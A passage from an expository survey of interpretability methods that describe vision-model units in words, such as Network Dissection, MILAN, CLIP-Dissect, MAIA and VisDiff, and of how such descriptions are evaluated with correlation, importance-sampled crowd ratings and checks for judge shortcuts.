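Adebayo and colleagues also checked for false alarms and found that heatmaps could make a model appear to rely on a shortcut when it did not. The trojan surveys have no equivalent check, since every question concerned a class with a planted trigger. Someone who sees a trigger in every set of pictures could therefore score well and still be a poor auditor, because most classes in a real model contain no trojan.

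## Machine-written descriptions, and checking any description

Programs that write descriptions range from ones that search a fixed list of labels to language models that run their own experiments. People and all of these programs can produce plausible but wrong descriptions, so the same checks apply to both.

### Programs that describe a unit

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, regard Network Dissection (2017) as perhaps the first program to describe single neurons in words. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object, material or other concept. For each unit, the program marks the pixels where the activation exceeds a high threshold. It then compares this active area with the area of each label across the whole collection:

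IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area).

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the active area covers 1,000 pixels, the label "horse" covers 1,500 and the two share 500, the IoU is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The label with the highest IoU becomes the description.

A unit can only receive a label from Broden, which lacks many of the animal species that units in the late layers of an ImageNet classifier respond to. Later programs combine labels. Compositional Explanations joins them with logical operators, as in "cat OR dog", and Clustered Compositional Explanations does this separately for five ranges of activation. INVERT combines the class labels of whole images, so it doesn't need marked pixels.

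MILAN writes free text, which it learned to do from the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS. Given a unit's top images with the active regions marked, it searches for the description *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | regions) − *λ* log *p*(*d*).

The first term is high if an annotator who saw these regions would probably write *d*. The second lowers the score of phrases that annotators often write whatever the regions show. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "striped fur" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.002. "Animal" is more likely for these regions, but only twice as likely as it is in general, while "striped fur" is 20 times as likely. With *λ* = 1, MILAN would output "striped fur".

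CLIP-Dissect describes a unit with a word from a long list, without needing marked pixels or human descriptions. It uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each image in the probe dataset, then chooses the word that fits the unit's strongly activating images much better than it fits images in general. Describing the 2,048 units in a layer of ResNet-50 takes about five minutes.

Describe-and-Dissect removes the fixed list by combining three existing models:

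1. A captioning model describes crops from the unit's top images.
2. A language model condenses the captions into a few candidate descriptions.
3. An image generator draws each candidate, and the program keeps the one whose pictures activate the unit most.

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, is a language model that chooses which tools to use to study a unit. It can look at the unit's top images, generate new images or edit existing ones, and measure the unit's activation each time. For the unit whose top images all showed yellow cars, it could repaint a car red and check whether the activation falls. This is closest to what a careful researcher would do, but it is slow and expensive. Using MAIA, Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to describe 100 units of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. These totals include second attempts for roughly 10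 and 20 units, respectively, that had received no description the first time.

All of these programs except Clustered Compositional Explanations and INVERT concentrate on strong activations. Linear Explanations instead fits the whole range. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and predicts the activation on an image *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*x*) + …,

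where each *c* is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. In this example, a photograph of a dog should produce an activation of 3, a cat 2 and both together 5. The program chooses the concepts and weights that best fit the unit's actual activations. The values of *c* come from the dataset's class labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that estimates how well a phrase fits an image. A researcher who wants a simple description can limit the sum to one concept.

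### Describing how two sets of images differ

A large set of images is difficult to describe on its own because too many things are true of it. "There are cars" is true of any set of street scenes and useless to someone studying them. Comparing the set with a second one makes it clearer which properties are worth mentioning. For a unit, the two sets could be the images that activate it and those that don't.

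VisDiff, the system that Dunlap and colleagues used to compare classifiers, has two parts. A proposer suggests differences after looking at a few images, and a ranker tests the suggestions on all of them:

1. Draw 20 random images from each set and describe each one with BLIP-2, a captioning model.
2. Give the captions to GPT-4 and ask for properties that are more common in the first set.
3. Repeat with new random images and pool the suggestions.
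4. Use CLIP to measure how well each suggestion fits every image in both sets.
5. Discard suggestions for which the sets don't differ significantly, and rank the rest by how often a random image from the first set fits better than a random image from the second.

To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues assembled 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. They collected 150 of the pairs through web searches and divided these into three levels of difficulty. An easy pair compares dogs playing in parks with cats playing in parks, and a hard one compares people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. GPT-4 graded each answer as a match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).

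| Difficulty | Best-ranked description | Best of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 61% | 80% |

GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.80 with the average grades of four people, so these scores are reasonably trustworthy. The gap between the columns means that VisDiff often found the right difference but ranked something else above it, so it helps to read several of its suggestions.

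Real sets are rarely as clean as those in the benchmark, so Dunlap and colleagues also swapped some images between the sets in the hard pairs. With 30% of the images swapped, the best-ranked description's score fell from 63% to 49%, a fairly small loss.

Other methods can also confirm VisDiff's suggestions. When VisDiff compared images that two ResNet classifiers got wrong with images they got right, its top suggestions included "people interacting with objects". Dunlap and colleagues then used a separate program to find images containing people. ResNet-50 was 67.2% accurate on those images and 70.0% on images without people, so the suggestion was right, although the effect was small.

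A rare difference is harder to find than a noisy one. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new fashion for pink cars. Suppose that 5% of the new photographs show a pink car and none of the old ones do. If random pairs of one new and one old photograph are compared, with ties counting as half, "pink" scores 0.525. If bright sunlight appears in 60% of the new photographs and 50% of the old ones, "sunny" scores 0.55 and ranks higher, even though pink cars may be the more interesting change. The proposer may also miss the pink cars, since a random sample of 20 new photographs would include only one with a pink car on average.

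Truetsch and colleagues adapt VisDiff's approach to driving data by comparing single objects instead of whole street scenes. They crop the image around each car or pedestrian, leave some of the surroundings visible and draw a red box around the object. This makes objects in crowded scenes harder to overlook. Their benchmark has 320 pairs of sets and includes tests with rare differences.

VisDiff depends on what its captioning model describes. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) notes that BLIP-2's captions tend to be too generic and replaces them with a graph of information about each set. It reports better descriptions than VisDiff in five of six cases, but six cases are too few to establish much.

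The problem is much worse in a specialised field. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of sets of chest X-rays. The differences were known from radiologists' reports, and radiologists had validated the pairs. VisDiff's top-ranked description scored 1.8%, equivalent to one correct pair.

Shen and colleagues then replaced VisDiff's components one at a time, which helps show which part was failing. With BLIP-2's captions, VisDiff's suggestions included the right difference only 29% of the time. A captioning model trained on chest X-rays raised this to 78%, but the best-ranked description still scored only 10%, because CLIP couldn't recognise the right answer. A version of CLIP trained on X-rays raised that score to 29%. The full system, RadDiff, also shows the images to the language model, revises its suggestions over several rounds and zooms in on relevant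 regions. It scored 47% overall but only 23% on the 13 hardest pairs.

VisDiff would have given a radiologist fluent descriptions that were almost all wrong. So high scores on everyday photographs are no reason to trust a general-purpose system with medical images.

### A contest with a human summariser

VisDiff follows an earlier system for text by Zhong and colleagues, who compared their system's descriptions with a person's. They automatically sorted Wikipedia sentences into 64 clusters and chose ten of the clusters at random. For each one, a researcher read 20 sentences and wrote a description, then read the system's five best descriptions and picked the one he preferred. Crowd workers judged how well each description distinguished sentences in the cluster from other sentences.

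The system's descriptions were right for 80% of pairs of sentences on average, and the researcher's for 77%. This is encouraging for a system built on GPT-3, but the comparison was small and involved only one person. He also chose among the system's answers, so its score partly reflects his choices. The result is better evidence for having a person choose among machine-written descriptions than for leaving the person out. The comparison also used text, which the system can read directly without depending on captions.

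### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

The usual way to check a description is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the description fits them. If all the top images show yellow cars, "cars" passes this test, even if the unit doesn't respond to cars of any other color.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain the problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Rating a description on top images measures only its recall:

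recall = (images that activate the unit and fit the description) / (images that activate the unit).

Precision has the same numerator but divides by the number of images that fit the description. Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives their scores and adds the correlation between the description and the activations.

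| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, though "animal" is too broad, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, though "dog" and "cat" are too narrow. "Pet" scores highest on both IoU and correlation. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the description fits every image and so can't predict differences in activation. "Depictions", the single word that came closest to the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS, would fail in the same way.

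Correlation has the further advantage of using the activations themselves, without a cutoff between active and inactive images. If *a* is the activation on an image and *c* is 1 when the image fits the description and 0 when it doesn't, the correlation is

*ρ* = average of (*a* − mean of *a*)(*c* − mean of *c*) / (*σ*ₐ*σ*_c),

where each *σ* is a standard deviation. To score well, a description has to fit the images with high activations and not fit those with low ones.

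Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any measure of quality. One randomly removes half of a concept's correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds extra labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tested, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

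One popular measure that failed is the AUC, the probability that a random image that fits the description activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 images include ten dogs and ten cats, and a unit responds only to those 20, all equally. The description "dog" leaves out half of what the unit responds to, but its AUC is 0.995, because each dog image activates the unit more than 980 of the 990 non-dog images and ties with the ten cats. The correlation between the description and the unit's activation is 0.70, which makes the omission much easier to see.

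Ji and colleagues generated images from the description "curly dense coat" and measured how strongly they activated the unit. This check is closer to measuring precision. It catches descriptions that are too broad but misses ones that are too narrow, so "dog" would pass for the pet unit. Rating top images has the opposite weakness, so it makes sense to use both checks when measuring the correlation is impractical.

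### Paying people to check

To measure the correlation exactly, someone has to judge whether the description fits every image in the probe dataset. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $600 per description with three raters per image. Judging only a random sample is cheaper but works badly for rare concepts. If 1% of images show a concept, a random sample of 90 images has a 40% chance of containing no examples of it.

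They therefore sample some images much more often than others. SigLIP first makes a rough guess at whether each image fits the description. The chance of choosing an image is then roughly proportional to

|standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate|.

Standardising a value means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Images that have a high activation and also seem to fit the description are chosen most often. To correct for this, the calculation gives each answer a weight inversely proportional to the image's chance of selection. An image that was 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one-hundredth as much. This importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

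The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues had nine people judge each of 300 images for clear concepts such as "lizard", and found that about 13% of the answers were wrong. At that error rate, most "yes" answers for a rare concept are wrong. If ten of 1,000 images show the concept, raters will correctly say "yes" to about nine of them and wrongly say "yes" to about 129 of the other 990. Only about 6% of the "yes" answers are then correct.

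Asking a second person helps less than one might expect. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an image really shows the concept after two "yes" votes:

(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31.

A majority vote would count this image as showing the concept, although it probably doesn't. A third "yes" raises the probability to 75%. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because several people looking for lizards could mistake the same salamander for one.

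The result also depends on how likely the image was to show the concept before anyone voted. Oikarinen and colleagues can take this starting probability from SigLIP instead of assuming 1% for every image. If SigLIP gives an image a 50% chance, two "yes" votes raise it to 98%. Combining votes this way cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two improvements reduced the estimated cost of checking 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720 for the same accuracy.

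They used the method to compare five programs on 100 random units from each of two ImageNet classifiers. Every program had to give a single simple description, so Linear Explanations could use only one concept. The first two columns use a starting probability of 1%. The last column averages these results with results that start from SigLIP's estimates.

| Program | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Overall average |
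|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

These correlations are all low. Even at 0.19, a description accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Raters' mistakes may lower the figures, and a yes-or-no description can't match every change in activation, but the typical description still leaves out most of what determines how strongly a unit responds.

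The lead of Linear Explanations deserves some caution. It chooses its concepts using SigLIP, which the overall average also relies on. In the first two columns, its lead is only slightly larger than the statistical error. Two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, had also developed both of the top programs. Still, Linear Explanations came first in every comparison, plausibly because it is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations.

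MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than INVERT, despite using language models. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the two methods write overly specific descriptions because they concentrate on the top images, and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit. The language models were also fairly weak by current standards (GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 8B for Describe-and-Dissect).

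Longer descriptions score better but are harder to read and remember. In a test that used SigLIP instead of people to judge the images, allowing Linear Explanations to combine several class labels raised its correlation for ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.29. These descriptions used more than four labels on average.

### Newer models and contrasting images

People and models can describe a unit better if they also see images that resemble its top images but don't activate it. If the top images show cats in cartons, adding pictures of cats without cartons makes it clear that the carton matters. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, tested this with InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, much stronger vision–language models than the BLIP-2 used by VisDiff.

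For each top image, they used CLIP to find the most similar image that activated the unit less than its average. They then gave the model two grids, one of nine top images and one of nine contrasting images, and asked what was present only in the first. For 200 sparse-autoencoder features, the models produced an average of 529 different descriptions out of 600, compared with 390 when they saw only top images. The new descriptions also predicted the activations significantly better for all but one of the InternVL models. The largest gain was over 18%, for the version of InternVL3 with 38 billion weights.

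Bouanani and colleagues also use the contrasting images to choose among candidate descriptions. CLIP represents each top image as a list of numbers *u* and its contrasting image as a list *v*, both scaled to length 1. Their method, CSP, subtracts the part that the two have in common:

*u* − *γ*(*u* · *v*)*v*.

It adds up the results over all the pairs, giving more weight to higher activations, and picks the closest description according to CLIP. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". A cat in a carton is (0.6, 0.8) and a cat alone is (0, 1), so the closest description of the original image would be "cat". With *γ* = 1, the subtraction leaves (0.6, 0), and the description becomes "carton".

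The subtraction can go too far. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals from similar surroundings. CSP removed everything related to animals and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With *γ* = 0.5 it chose "African elephant".

The table averages results over units from two ResNet classifiers and two sparse autoencoders. All four methods could choose from a standard list of class names or from descriptions that InternVL3 had written using contrasting images. CSP extends SemanticLens. Activation is a percentage of the unit's highest activation on real images, and SigLIP provided the judgements for the correlation.

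| Method | Activation on generated images | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 45% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 43% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Linear Explanations | 40% | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| SemanticLens | 40% | 0.85 | 0.25 |

CSP is best at finding a description whose pictures activate the unit strongly, and Linear Explanations is best at describing the unit's whole range of activations. Using InternVL3's descriptions raised the correlation for Linear Explanations across the whole range only from 0.276 to 0.283. This suggests that weak language models weren't the main reason for the low correlations in earlier studies. A short phrase may be too little to describe how a unit responds to all images.

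Better models may matter more in medicine. Bouanani and colleagues applied the methods to 64 features of a model for skin lesions. InternVL tended to give generic, non-medical descriptions, so they used GPT-5.2 instead. With *γ* = 0.5, CSP's correlation was 0.17 when the only candidate descriptions were eight diagnoses. It rose to 0.22 with GPT-5.2's descriptions of the top images, and to 0.25 when GPT-5.2 was also given contrasting images. In one case, most methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photograph was taken. The contrasting images were close-ups of the same kind, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks". They evaluated the descriptions with a model trained on dermatology images, so it would be worth having dermatologists confirm the results.

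*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise descriptions of a unit repeatedly. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. In each round, the language model is given the scores so far and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the model proposes a broader concept that summarises the best three. For one unit, the initial candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the process arrived at "weightlifting". Across all units, the language model's own proposals won about 25% of the time, and the initial class names won the rest.

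How far LINE outperforms other methods depends on the measure. In a test with generated images, its average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. But the average correlation with activations on real images was only about 0.05 for LINE and 0.04 for Describe-and-Dissect. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on the two vision transformers. On the four convolutional networks, LINE and Describe-and-Dissect had about the same average correlation, although LINE's AUC was much higher.

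Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails the sanity checks and that LINE and the test used the same image generator. When they gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above that of the other programs. LINE therefore seems good at finding something that activates a unit strongly, which isn't the same as describing everything the unit responds to. Its language model was again the small Llama 3.1 8B, so the study gives little evidence of what the strongest current models could do in the same loop.

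### Scores that don't depend on the description

Most recent comparisons use a model as the judge because it is cheaper than paying people. SigLIP ranked the five programs in Oikarinen and colleagues' study in much the same order as people did, which supports using it to compare methods. But a judge can score well for reasons unrelated to the description.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that this is possible with widely used scoring data for language models. The data cover units in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2, which process only text, so the findings don't directly apply to vision models.

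In one common test, called fuzzing, a judge reads a description of a unit and a text in which some words or parts of words are marked, then decides whether the marked parts fit the description. A judge could do well just by counting the marks, partly because of how the software chooses what to mark. In texts that activate the unit, it marks only the parts with high activations, an average of 1.9 per text for GPT-2 small. In texts that don't activate the unit, it marked an average of 3.6.

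Chen tested such a rule on 1,001 stored scoring runs for 500 units. When given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, the rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing would give 0.5. The language models used as judges achieved 0.838. A version that calculated the number from the marks alone still achieved 0.902 on 500 new units. The way the software cropped the texts created another shortcut. In 91% of the activating texts, the highest activation was exactly in the middle, so always predicting a peak there gave a correlation of 0.73 without any description.

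The judges may not have used the counting shortcut. When Chen gave the two kinds of text matching numbers of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but that of Llama 3.1 70B, the only original judge he could retest, hardly changed. His tests also didn't show that published rankings of methods or units are wrong. His warning is about absolute scores, because 0.84 is less impressive when a rule that ignores the description can get 0.97.

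Tests for vision models could also contain shortcuts. In Chiaburu and colleagues' test, a language model judges a mixture of top images and random ones. The top images often resemble one another, so a judge might pick them out without using the description. Chen's remedy would work here too. Researchers can repeat the test with other units' descriptions and report both scores. In his own test on newly cropped texts, a judge's average correlation was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the descriptions were responsible for the score.
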